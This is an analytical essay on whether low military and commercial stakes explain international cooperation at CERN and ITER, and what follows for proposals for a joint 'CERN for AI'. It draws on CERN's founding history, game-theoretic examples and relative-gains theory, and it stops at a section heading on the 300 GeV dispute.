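# Whether low military and commercial stakes explain cooperation at CERN and ITER

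## What is the low-stakes explanation of CERN and ITER?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments set up in the 1950s and still run jointly. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in southern France. Both are very expensive and bring together countries that compete or quarrel elsewhere, so people who want governments to develop artificial intelligence jointly often cite them as models.

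The low-stakes explanation is a common claim that states cooperate at CERN and ITER because they expect little near-term military or commercial advantage from colliders and fusion experiments. A military stake is what a state expects to gain or lose in armed strength from having, lacking or sharing a technology. A commercial stake is what firms or states expect to earn or lose in markets from having, lacking or sharing it.

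### The two projects

CERN's main machine is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre underground ring that accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and collides them. Detectors record the debris, which physicists use to work out what matter is made of and which forces act on it. The best-known result is the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. *A Science4Peace initiative* (2024), a paper on sanctions in science, reports that the big experimental collaborations have up to 4,000 scientists each.

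CERN has 25 member states, which owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026 under its scale of contributions. Germany pays 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6, while Estonia pays less than 0.2. Associate members, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and Türkiye, add about 43 million francs. The CERN Council approves the budget and appoints the director-general, and every member state has one vote regardless of its contribution. Each state sends one scientist and one administrator to the Council, according to Lucibella's *CERN*, a 2014 article for the laboratory's sixtieth anniversary. The common budget pays for the accelerators. Separate international groups fund and build the detectors, so trouble with one detector need not delay everything else.

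ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold hot fuel in place (magnetic confinement) while nuclei of heavy hydrogen fuse and release energy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for at least 400 seconds. Construction began in 2010, with first plasma planned for 2018, but the schedule has since slipped a long way. The American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility* gives 2034 as the start of research operation and 2039 as the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mix that produces the large energy yields.

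According to ITER, Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other six members bears 9.1 per cent. Members contribute nine-tenths of this in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings that they procure from their own industries. ITER's *Governance week* (2026) describes the ITER Council, which represents all seven members, as the project's highest governing body. Each member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates. Prototype power plants should follow after the collaboration, and each member is preparing its own industry for that step.

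*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI" as an international project whose members would share the cost of building and running a very large computing cluster for AI research. Proposed uses for the cluster range from training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) to safety research alone. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts.

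### The argument in steps

Written out, the low-stakes case against such a project has four premises and a conclusion:

1. CERN and ITER cooperate easily.
2. Their research offers little near-term military or commercial advantage.
3. They cooperate easily because it offers so little.
4. Frontier AI offers a great deal of both.
5. So CERN and ITER are poor models for a joint AI lab, an organisation in which several states, perhaps with companies, fund and govern AI research or development together.

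Physicists made the causal claim in step 3 before anyone applied it to AI. Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, told Lucibella that a clear common goal of fundamental research "alleviates a lot of the conflict". In his part of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025), John Ellis writes that CERN's insistence on avoiding any association with military research played a key role in making it a global centre. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States.

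However, Ellis is describing a policy, while step 3 is about the subject matter of the research. He recalls a visit to a prospective partner that ended early because the group worked on military lasers, and another approach that was dropped once CERN learned that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. Stakes can be low because nobody knows how to make a weapon out of a Higgs boson, or because an organisation's rules exclude sensitive work. The difference matters for AI because a joint lab could copy CERN's rules but could not make its research as remote from military and commercial use as particle physics is.

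### Frazier's version

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, gives a detailed application to AI in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024). He wants governments to study the risks of AI before they regulate it. He thinks only an international body could bring together enough money, expertise and independence to do this, and he asks whether CERN or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the better model. He does not discuss ITER.

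Frazier begins his account of CERN with its founding Convention, which limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and bars work for military requirements. He reads these limits as prohibiting commercial as well as military aims, although the article he quotes names only the military ones. He argues that the purely scientific mission encouraged researchers to collaborate and kept CERN out of disputes over matters such as revenue-sharing agreements. Members could also be relaxed about money, and accepted that they had no guarantee of a fair return, the rule in some other organisations that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to its contribution. Several members closed national physics laboratories and moved the staff and funds to CERN.

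Frazier doubts that AI research can copy any of this. He calls the line from particle collisions to weapons "attenuated (if not nonexistent)", whereas national-security analysts expect AI to become part of defence strategy and some insist on it. Governments also want AI industries, so they may refuse to hand over data, experts and computing power. Frazier notes that the United States was already denying advanced chips to China when he wrote, and had pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports. He adds that barriers also exist between friendly states, since American law keeps Japanese nationals out of sensitive research that the US government sponsors.

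This is good evidence that states guard AI, but weaker evidence about why CERN worked, because Frazier also credits the post-war appetite for international institutions, a small founding group of neighbouring countries with similar values, early agreement on the organisation's purpose, and a governing structure that left scientists alone. Since CERN had all of these at once, we cannot tell from this case alone how much of its success was due to low stakes, and Frazier does not compare it with a laboratory that had the other advantages but not low stakes.

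Frazier prefers an "IPCC for AI". Governments and observer organisations nominate experts to the IPCC, who assess published research on climate change, put their drafts through several rounds of review and produce reports for a panel of 195 governments that works by consensus. The IPCC runs no laboratories, so a similar body for AI would need far less money than a central laboratory, and it would suit a field whose researchers are scattered. Frazier also sees weaknesses in this model. The IPCC depends on voluntary funding, and when the United States stopped paying in 2017, the IPCC lost 2 million dollars, nearly half its annual operating expenses. Its assessments take six or seven years, which is much too long for AI, and AI experts may not volunteer their time as climate scientists do.

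The IPCC is evidence that high stakes don't always prevent cooperation. Governments of countries that export oil, gas or coal take part even though climate policy threatens their revenues. But the panel asks them only to nominate experts, comment on drafts and, if they choose, contribute money. Frazier's preference makes most sense if stakes matter in proportion to what members must hand over.

He does not dismiss the CERN model entirely. He writes that states might share more if they could first agree on a narrow mission of risk research, because they would have some assurance that their data and computing power would not directly serve another member's military or commercial aims. He recommends that the founding document rule out commercial research. Still, he concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice.

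### What "near-term" and "easily" should mean

Unless "near-term" is defined, the low-stakes explanation can be made to fit any evidence. A usable definition of a near-term advantage is one that governments expected within about ten years of committing themselves to the project. Ten years is arbitrary, but it is roughly the period in which a weapons programme or a new product can benefit the people who approve it. The definition refers to what governments expected because later surprises could not have influenced their decision. For example, the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989, has had enormous commercial value, but no government joined CERN in the 1950s to get it.

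On this definition, ITER's electricity is a distant prospect. Even the original schedule put first plasma eight years after the start of construction, with about twenty years of experiments planned. But firms with ITER contracts earn money and learn to make difficult components during construction, so step 2 is less secure for ITER than for CERN. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes companies and investors in frontier AI who see a clear financial return and are already willing to invest tens of billions of dollars.

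"Easily" could describe how countries join, stay, pay or share results, and some of these can be easy while others are hard. The two projects seem to have done best at sharing results. CERN's Convention requires publication, and every ITER member gets all the knowledge the project produces. Joining has also gone fairly well, since ITER's members include the United States, China and Russia. Britain dropped out of ITER because it had left Euratom, the EU's nuclear research body, after Brexit, and its exit had little to do with fusion.

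The evidence that low stakes keep countries working together is mixed. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council decided at the end of 2023 to let its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024. Altmann and colleagues, who oppose the decision, point out that CERN did not exclude scientists in this way even during the Cold War. Russia remains a full member of ITER. If low stakes protected scientific ties from politics, CERN should have kept its ties with Russia better than ITER did, because its science is purer, but the opposite happened. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Russia was never a CERN member state, so the Council could let the agreements lapse. At ITER, Russia is a party to the founding agreement and supplies parts that the machine needs before it can start.

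Paying has been the hardest part. CERN's members can be generous. The CERN Council (2026) waived Ukraine's contribution for the year and spread the shortfall among the member states, though it was only about a million francs. But the historian John Krige told Lucibella of "incredible fights in Britain" over what the country could afford for CERN, because the money came out of the science budget. When Lucibella wrote, ITER was years late, with a projected overrun of billions of dollars. Its members had chosen which components to build largely according to national interest, and Spiropulu judged that "the politics became more important than the project". ITER (2025) has since reported that work is running slightly ahead of the schedule it reset in 2024 and below the planned cost, but "easily" still does not describe its first decade well. Step 1 would be defensible if it said that states have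 readily joined these projects and shared the results, but have argued about money and, at ITER, let national interests decide who built what.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Step 3 has the same trouble as "easily", because "because" can carry claims of very different strength.

| Low stakes are... | Claim | What would count against it | What follows for a joint AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
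| Necessary | States run projects like these together only when the stakes are low | A project in which states shared a high-stakes technology, including the knowledge of how it works | It will fail while the stakes stay high |
| Sufficient | Where the stakes are low, states cooperate | A low-stakes project that states refused to join, abandoned or would not fund | Nothing |
| Helpful | Low stakes make cooperation likelier or smoother, alongside other causes | Similar projects that fare equally well whatever the stakes, or better when the stakes are high | It will be harder, by an unknown amount |

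Critics of a CERN for AI often want to rule it out entirely, and only the claim that low stakes are necessary for cooperation would let them. That claim is also the easiest to refute, because a single case of high-stakes cooperation would disprove it. The case would have to be one in which states shared the part of the technology that makes the stakes high. A black-box arrangement, in which one state supplies a sealed machine and its partners only use it, doesn't count because that part isn't shared.

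The claim of sufficiency is irrelevant to AI even if it is true, because "low stakes guarantee cooperation" does not imply that high stakes prevent it. It is still worth testing, since it bears on how much low stakes explain. There is some reason to doubt it, because states have less to fight over in research without military or commercial value, but also less reason to pay for it. Frazier recounts how the US House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle-physics machine that some opponents thought less deserving than research on the world's pressing problems. That was an American project, so it is not a direct counterexample. CERN now faces a similar question about its next and larger collider, for which it must first seek political support and money, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*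 (2026).

The claim that low stakes merely help cooperation is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to refute. No single case can refute it, and anyone who loses the argument that low stakes are necessary can fall back on it. Testing it requires comparing cases in which the countries are roughly the same but the stakes differ. CERN's history may provide such a comparison. Its directorate proposed a collaboration on fusion in 1958, but *Fusion divided* (2024) recounts that no joint research programme resulted.

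## Why would military or commercial stakes make cooperation harder?

The low-stakes explanation is incomplete without a reason why military or commercial stakes would hinder cooperation. International relations theorists point to states' fear that a partner will gain more than they do. Economists have studied what happens when nobody can own research results, and their work also helps explain why secrets leak. But higher stakes can also make states more willing to share.

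### Relative gains

Relative gains are how much one party gains compared with a partner who may become a rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the worry about them into a formula, which Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his article of that name, reproduces:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. The state cares about the gap because a partner that gains more might later turn that advantage into military or bargaining power.

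Suppose a state would gain 6 from a deal and its partner would gain 10. If the state gives the gap in gains a weight of k, the deal is worth 6 − 4k to it. The state accepts if k is 1, since the deal is then worth 2, but refuses once k exceeds 1.5, even though it gives up a gain of 6. A transfer of 2 from the partner solves the problem because each side then gains 8. Often a smaller transfer is enough. If k is 2, any transfer above 0.4 will do, so the partner can keep nearly all of its gain.

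States do make such payments. The economist Scott Barrett describes one in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Under the 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries compensated developing countries for the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. Accountants could estimate that cost, but it is much harder to say what sum would make up for a rival's better weapons.

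In Grieco's formula, higher stakes make a deal harder only if they make the split less equal or raise k. If both gains grow tenfold, to 60 and 100, the first state still refuses only when k exceeds 1.5. A military technology probably raises k, since the partner can use its gain directly against the state that helped produce it. A commercial technology probably raises k less directly, by adding to the wealth that pays for the partner's armed forces. But k also depends on who the partner is. Belgium has little reason to fear a Dutch gain in almost any technology, which may be why having neighbours as founders helped CERN.

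The number of states matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argues that the usual conclusions about international politics do not follow. For example, suppose k is 2, so that the first state would refuse the deal above, but two other states will go ahead without it and gain 8 each. If it joins, it gains 6 and the others gain 10 each, an outcome it values at −2. If it stays out, it gains nothing and the others gain 8 each, an outcome it values at −16. It joins because refusing would leave it further behind. Relative gains are therefore a weaker obstacle at ITER, which has seven members, than in a project between two superpowers.

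Robert Powell, another political scientist, asked why a state would care about the gap. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves, but one that falls behind may be attacked. If war would do little enough harm to the attacker to be worth fighting, a partner's larger gain is dangerous and cooperation breaks down. If war would do too much harm, the gap doesn't matter. On this view, k depends on whether a lead in a technology would make an attack worthwhile, so it isn't a fixed attitude.

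In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the argument they are supposed to test. He finds Powell's model more constructive but thinks it ignores other reasons for states to care about the gap in gains.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that the distinction between absolute and relative gains "obscures more than it reveals". In its example, India accepts the status quo in a dispute with China. China keeps what it has, India gets less than it wants, and later goodwill does not change that. This is right about goods like territory, where one side's share comes out of the other's. Scientific knowledge is different because both sides can have all of it. A technology can have both properties, because two states can both know how to build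 a missile but can't both be ahead in missiles.

### Appropriability

Commercial stakes depend heavily on appropriability, the extent to which whoever pays for research can keep its benefits from others. The standard analysis comes from the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962).

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information, which is expensive to discover but costs almost nothing to copy. A firm that sells a piece of information can therefore lose its monopoly to the first buyer. Patents help only in part, because no patent office could administer charges on everyone who benefits from a discovery. In Arrow's example, an inventor finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, the inventor would have to charge everyone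 who uses the metal for that reason, everyone whom the result prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those people find.

Arrow concludes that a market economy invests too little in research, and that the shortfall is greatest for basic research, whose results are useful mainly as a starting point for more research. A firm can profit from funding basic research only if it can stop others from using the results, and restricting their use slows invention in general. He therefore wants governments or other nonprofit bodies to finance research.

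Arrow was writing about firms, but governments have a similar choice. If physicists publish everything they learn from a collider, a country gets the knowledge whether or not it helped to pay, so no single country has much reason to fund the machine alone. The funders also lose no sales by sharing the results. Both facts favour a joint project, and both change if a funder can keep the profits from the results. A firm or state that expects to own a profitable technology will pay for it alone and will want to keep others out. Commercial stakes can therefore prevent a joint project without any quarrel, because somebody is already willing to do the work without partners.

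Nelson later corrected part of this picture in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). He writes that he had been "partly captive" to the idea that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, and that his own study of the transistor changed his mind. He now places most modern research in fields that seek both deep understanding and practical solutions, including cancer research, materials science and computer science. He had also assumed that nobody could patent scientific findings, but the courts proved him wrong. Nearly a century before the 2006 paper, an American court had allowed a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline is never pure in nature, and patents on isolated genes later followed the same reasoning.

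These corrections make particle physics look unusual among the sciences. They also mean that how appropriable research is depends on more than its subject, because patent law can turn a discovery into property and a rule like CERN's duty to publish can keep it public. But members give up little under such a rule when the results have no obvious buyer, and they would give up much more in a field where companies earn money by keeping results to themselves.

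### Secrecy and leakage

A patent discloses how an invention works, so a government can't use one to protect a weapon it wants to keep secret. Secrecy is hard to maintain in a joint project. Arrow observes that using information productively reveals at least part of it, and that people take knowledge with them when they change employers. Both happen routinely at an international laboratory, where staff work with the technology and then return to their home countries.

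A firm that suffers a leak loses revenue, while a state may lose a military advantage and see the knowledge reach a country that never joined the project. Each additional partner adds to the risk. If every partner has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with two partners and 40 per cent with ten. Snidal argues that states worry less about relative gains in a larger group, but a larger group also gives them more reason to worry about secrecy.

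Secrecy also makes it hard to negotiate a joint project. Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. A state that claims a secret breakthrough and asks for better terms has the same problem. Its partners have only its word unless it reveals the breakthrough, which would give away what it was offering. A black-box arrangement, in which partners use a technology without learning how it works, avoids some of this problem but gives up on sharing the knowledge.

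### When high stakes favour sharing

Most of the effects of higher stakes described so far make cooperation harder. But higher stakes can also push states to cooperate, because they make competing more expensive and losing more damaging.

Suppose a technology costs 10 to develop alone and is worth 30 to whichever of two equal rivals gets it first. If they race, each spends 10 for a half chance of winning 30, so each expects to gain 5. If they share the work, each spends 5 and receives 12, for a gain of 7. Their shares total 24 rather than 30 because some of the value lies in being the sole owner. They still do better by sharing, so they share, even though the prize is large and neither cares about the other's welfare.

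A stronger rival may decide differently. It expects 30p − 10 from racing, where p is its chance of winning, and this is more than 7 once p exceeds about 57 per cent. What happens next depends on how far ahead it is:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader expects from a race | Rival expects from a race | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | They share equally |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | The leader prefers to race, unless the rival pays it between 1 and 5 to share |
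| 70% | 11 | −1 | The rival gives up, and the leader develops the technology alone and gains 20 |

In the middle row a deal is still possible because sharing produces 14 in total and racing only 10, so the rival can compensate the leader for joining and still come out ahead. In the last row the leader gets 20 by working alone, which is more than the combined 14 from sharing, so no division of the 14 would make it better off. A large lead is therefore a more serious obstacle than a large prize. Britain believed in 1958 that it was ahead of its neighbours in fusion research, and may have seen its position this way.

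Each side's beliefs about its chances matter as much as the true odds. If two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 60 per cent, they can't both be right, but each expects 8 from racing. They would need at least 16 between them to agree to share, and sharing produces only 14. Secrecy makes such overconfidence more likely because each side knows its own progress but has to guess at the other's.

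A larger prize can still break up a partnership of equals. If the payoffs double while the costs stay the same, a sole winner receives 60 and each sharer receives 24. Racing is then worth 20 to each rival, and sharing is worth 19. The rivals shared in the first version because it saved them 5 each in costs, but that saving no longer makes up for the smaller winnings they expect from sharing. With these proportions, equal rivals share only while the prize is less than five times the cost of developing the technology alone. This is a more exact form of the low-stakes explanation, but it assumes that sharing destroys a fifth of the prize. If sharing destroyed none of it, equal rivals would prefer to share whatever the size of the prize.

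Military stakes also differ from commercial ones because the loser may end up worse off than before. If the prize is again 30, but a state also loses 10 when its rival alone has the technology, the expected value of racing for equal rivals falls from 5 to 0, while sharing is still worth 7. When the rivals are unequal, the weaker state, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, used to give up. Now giving up means a certain loss of 10, while racing means an average loss of 8, so it stays in. The leader's expected gain then falls from 20 to 8, and a payment slightly above 1 will persuade it to share. Fear of a rival's technology can therefore lead states to share when the hope of profit alone would not.

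### The collider and other one-off projects

Suppose a collider costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of two states. A state that built it alone would lose 4, so neither will. If they split the cost, each pays 5 and gains 1. Each would prefer the other to build it and publish the results, but neither can expect that. When each promises to pay only if the other pays, both have good reason to keep their word.

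In his chapter for the task force, Barrett writes that countries need a joint project when its cost is higher than the benefit to any one of them but lower than their combined benefit. He thinks such projects will probably go ahead if the countries can coordinate their contributions. He offers CERN and ITER as examples, since neither would be likely to be worth its full cost to a single country. If one country's benefit exceeds the whole cost, it may act alone, as the United States did with polio vaccines, which an American charity paid to develop. In that case, the higher stake made a joint project unnecessary, but the knowledge still spread and the rest of the world used the vaccines.

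The comparison with the race does not fit the low-stakes explanation well, because each state gains 1 from sharing the collider, whereas each equal rival gains 7 from sharing the technology. The states would also not build the collider if its value fell slightly. If it were worth 4.9 to each state, the total benefit would be less than the cost.

States may underfund a project even when its benefits are enormous and they have no rivalry over it. According to Barrett's chapter, the eradication of smallpox took about 100 million dollars in outside assistance and has been worth about 1.35 billion dollars a year, including 350 million to industrial countries. No state had a military or commercial reason to want smallpox to survive in another country, yet the campaign nearly failed. About a third of the assistance came from compulsory contributions to the World Health Organization, and Barrett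 calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". Smallpox differs from a collider because every country had to eliminate the disease, but the episode is still good evidence that a lack of conflict does not guarantee funding.

Barrett developed these ideas in *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 book about goods that benefit every country, which he distinguishes by how much cooperation they need. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book describes a range from "weakest link" goods, which need every country, to "single best effort" goods, which need only one country or group to succeed. Ending polio is an example of the first, and diverting an asteroid of the second. An asteroid needs diverting only once, and physicists need to discover a particle only once (apart from checking the result). Countries that cut greenhouse gases, by contrast, must keep doing so for decades, and each is tempted to stop.

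A one-off project is therefore easier to organise, but people disagree about how readily states will pay for it. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* confidently predicts that governments would raise the money to deflect an asteroid that threatened human extinction. Anomaly is more cautious, noting that leaders would still prefer to let another country pay if it can afford to. Both may be right, since preventing extinction is a much stronger incentive than discovering a new particle.

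### Enforcement, shared danger and repeated dealings

In the race example, partners who agree to share do so. Suppose instead that one of them pays its 5 into the joint project, secretly spends another 5 on its own programme, and uses the joint results to finish first. It wins 30 after spending 10, a net gain of 20, while its honest partner loses 5. If both cheat, they are back in the race and each expects to gain 5. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were honest than if both cheated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett (1999) writes that when the parties play it only once and no higher authority can enforce an agreement, the result is "fatal to the collective good".

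The two-state collider doesn't have this problem, because a state that withholds its money gets no collider. In a table from *Why Cooperate?*, reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), Barrett marks enforcement as "not normally" difficult for single best efforts, but difficult for mutual restraint, where the benefit comes from countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Members of a joint project on a high-stakes technology may have to build it together and also refrain from building it separately, whereas CERN has never had to stop its members from running colliders in secret.

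AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term future of AI, applies this distinction to AI that would far surpass human abilities. It classes the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, and preventing any country from keeping the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. It considered a future in which governments lead development, so the analysis applies only partly to a field that companies lead. But it explains why states might find it easier to share safety research than to share control of a powerful system.

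The examples also leave out dangers that both sides face. If racing makes the rivals careless, it might add a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would reduce each side's payoff by 40, while a joint project would have time to avoid it. The expected payoff from racing would then fall by 4 for each side. In the version with doubled payoffs, equal rivals preferred racing by 20 to 19. With the added danger, racing is worth only 16, so they prefer sharing again. They change their preference only if both sides believe in the danger and think a joint project would reduce it.

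Repeated dealings can make up for weak enforcement, because a state that cheats may lose its partner's cooperation in later projects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating brings an immediate extra gain of 13. If the partner responds by racing in every later project, the cheater loses 2 each time, so it takes at least seven later projects of equal value to leave the cheater worse off. States that expect a long series of similar projects may be patient enough to cooperate. If the first winner gains a lasting military advantage, however, there may be no later project in which to punish it. CERN's members have had an easier problem because they have had to agree on a budget every year since the 1950s, and no single result would let one of them do without the others.

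## Was CERN free of such stakes, and was that enough?

The idea behind the low-stakes explanation is older than CERN. In December 1949 Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie at a conference on European culture in Lausanne. De Broglie proposed a research institution that several European states would fund together, so that it could take on work too large for any national laboratory. He expected states to cooperate more easily in science than in other fields, because material and national interests play a smaller part in it.

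De Broglie did not say what the institution should study. The founders' reasons for choosing a subject show what they thought would help or hinder cooperation.

### Accelerators instead of reactors

The main choice was between a nuclear reactor and a particle accelerator. A reactor splits uranium and can produce electricity or plutonium for bombs. Kowarski (1961), a physicist who helped found the laboratory, describes the dilemma in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. Governments were ready to fund atomic energy, but it "invited security-mindedness and separatism". The founders therefore wanted a subject that was outside the secrecy around uranium fission but close enough to it for the joint laboratory's successes to help their national programmes. High-energy physics was the obvious candidate.

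So the founders avoided high stakes, but they did not look for a subject that governments considered useless. *Cern's Early History Revisited* (Schopper, 2005) quotes a 1984 speech in which the American physicist Isidor Rabi said that the bomb's existence and success "had a large part in making CERN possible". Low stakes may explain why CERN could work in the open, but they don't explain why European governments paid for it so soon after a ruinous war.

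In June 1950, Rabi was a US delegate to a conference in Florence of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The conference adopted his resolution authorising UNESCO to help set up regional research centres in fields where one country's effort was "insufficient for the task". His model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which nine universities had founded together. Brookhaven was about to have both a large accelerator and a reactor, and many Europeans assumed Rabi was offering them the same combination.

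John Krige writes in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Physics Today, 2004) that Rabi repeatedly rejected the idea of a shared reactor. Rabi thought it would divide the members, because each government would put its national interest first and try to protect its own relationship with the United States in atomic matters. The shared equipment had to help rebuild European physics without directly adding to any member's industrial or military strength.

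This is the best evidence for step 3 of the low-stakes argument, since the people who planned the laboratory believed it and acted on it. But it is evidence only of what they expected. Nobody tried to build CERN with a reactor, so we don't know that it would have failed.

### Why the United States wanted a harmless subject

Krige (2005) argues in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that the United States favoured accelerators for its own political reasons. The French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, but he says this would have had to exclude West Germany, because Allied law still barred Germans from applied nuclear physics and from building reactors. Washington wanted West Germany to recover as a barrier to communism, but within European institutions that would limit its freedom to rearm. A joint accelerator laboratory suited both aims because it let German physicists return to the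 forefront of research in a place that did no military work.

According to the Physics Today article, the United States also stood to gain from the research itself. President Truman had announced his support for the hydrogen bomb earlier in 1950, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. If Europeans did basic research and published it, Americans could use the results while they worked on weapons. In 1952 Alan Waterman, the director of the US National Science Foundation, listed radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft among the technologies that Americans had perfected from foreign discoveries. An open laboratory would also let American scientists learn informally how capable their foreign colleagues were.

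Physics Today's review of Krige's *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* credits him with clearly establishing that CERN was partly meant to make European science apolitical, liberal and Western-leaning. If he is right, CERN's research had to be harmless because the political stakes were high. The United States might have been much less interested in a laboratory that had no bearing on Germany or the Soviet Union.

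Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, thinks Rabi's resolution mainly summed up what European physicists and politicians had already proposed, and points out that Rabi said he "bowed out" once UNESCO had adopted it. Krige replied that he was explaining Rabi's motives, not trying to reassign the credit. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Europeans wanted a joint laboratory before Rabi spoke, and he told them what kind the United States would welcome.

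### What military value did contemporaries see?

In 1950, not everyone could see how remote particle physics was from weapons. Krige writes that high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research as a whole, so physics still brought to mind bombs, power stations and state secrets. Accelerators also had military uses. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in California had adapted the magnets of its cyclotrons, an early type of accelerator, to separate uranium for the first atomic bombs. Around 1950, the laboratory started work on an accelerator intended to produce bomb material.

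In August 1948 the American military government in Germany refused to let physicists in Göttingen have a small accelerator with an energy of 30 million electronvolts. Less than two years later, Rabi named West Germany as a possible member of the new European laboratory, whose largest machine would eventually reach nearly a thousand times that energy. American policy on Germany had changed in the meantime, and the new machine would belong to a group of governments that could all see what it was doing, but accelerators were no less useful to a weapons programme than before.

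At CERN, cooperation helped to lower the stakes, which complicates the explanation that low stakes led to cooperation. The occupying powers worried about an accelerator under German control but not about a jointly owned one in Switzerland.

The physicists were probably worth more to a weapons programme than the machines were. Rabi was pleased when Lawrence's staff went back to work on weapons in 1950, and called them "the first team". CERN would train people with similar skills, and its member states could not stop them from later working on bombs at home. This was a real possibility, since Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and France was preparing to develop one. But every member state could send people to CERN, and none of those people would learn how to design a weapon there.

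If "near-term" means within ten years, step 2 holds for CERN's results, because no government seems to have expected them to produce a weapon, but it is less certain for CERN's people.

### What Article II does

The founders wrote their choice of subject into CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Besides the limit to pure science that Frazier quotes, Article II requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It then lists what the organisation may do, mainly building and running accelerator laboratories and promoting cooperation between physicists.

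CERN's ban on military work keeps weapons projects, and the secrecy they need, out of the laboratory. Its duty to publish prevents any member from getting a lead over the others by keeping results to itself, so members have less reason to worry about relative gains. But neither rule stops a member's own weapons scientists from reading CERN's papers.

Article III also lets members withhold anything whose disclosure they think would harm their security, although they must make it easier for people and technical information to move between them. Britain and France could therefore join without giving the other members access to their weapons programmes, where the stakes were highest.

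John Ellis, writing in Altmann and colleagues, believes CERN has always enforced the military ban strictly. It turns away institutes that do military research unless they physically separate their military and civilian groups, with fences across the campus. Even then, only the civilian groups may work with CERN. Non-member countries sign agreements to use the results of their cooperation only for non-military purposes. About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries work on CERN's projects, and Ellis admits it is difficult to check that all of them respect its peaceful mission.

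Ellis is an insider arguing against military research at another laboratory, DESY in Hamburg, so he has a reason to present CERN's rule as a success. His account still helps explain how the rule works. CERN can check what an institute does and where, but it has no practical way to control what thousands of physicists later do with their knowledge, though this matters little as long as that knowledge is about the Higgs boson.

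### Contracts, sites and spin-offs

CERN's members have always had commercial interests in it, although these come mostly from building and hosting the machines and much less from the discoveries.

CERN gives away much of what it could try to own. In a notice at the front of Kowarski's 1961 history, CERN promises to claim no property rights in any invention the report describes, and offers it freely to research institutions and manufacturers. But a contract to supply magnets can go to only one firm, which keeps the revenue and whatever it learns from the work. CERN buys through competitive tenders and doesn't guarantee members a fair return, but it tracks how much each member's industry receives and can give firms from members with a low return a chance to match the lowest bid.

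The founders were already competing to host the laboratory in 1952. Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem and Longjumeau, near Paris, were all candidates, and the Dutch delegate Jan Hendrik Bannier later recalled an "amazing battle" over them, according to Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics. CERN says on a web page about its beginnings that none of the states was keen to have the laboratory on its soil, but this is hard to reconcile with the competition between them. Geneva was chosen, and the canton then had to campaign against local opposition before its voters approved the laboratory in a referendum.

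Private companies can have an interest in CERN too. In October 2026, CERN made an agreement with Mistral, a French developer of AI models. Article II doesn't rule out such agreements, but CERN must still publish its own results.

These commercial stakes are real but limited. The contracts together can't be worth more than CERN spends. Losing them would disappoint a government and some of its firms, but would not let a rival dominate an industry.

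### The 300 GeV dispute

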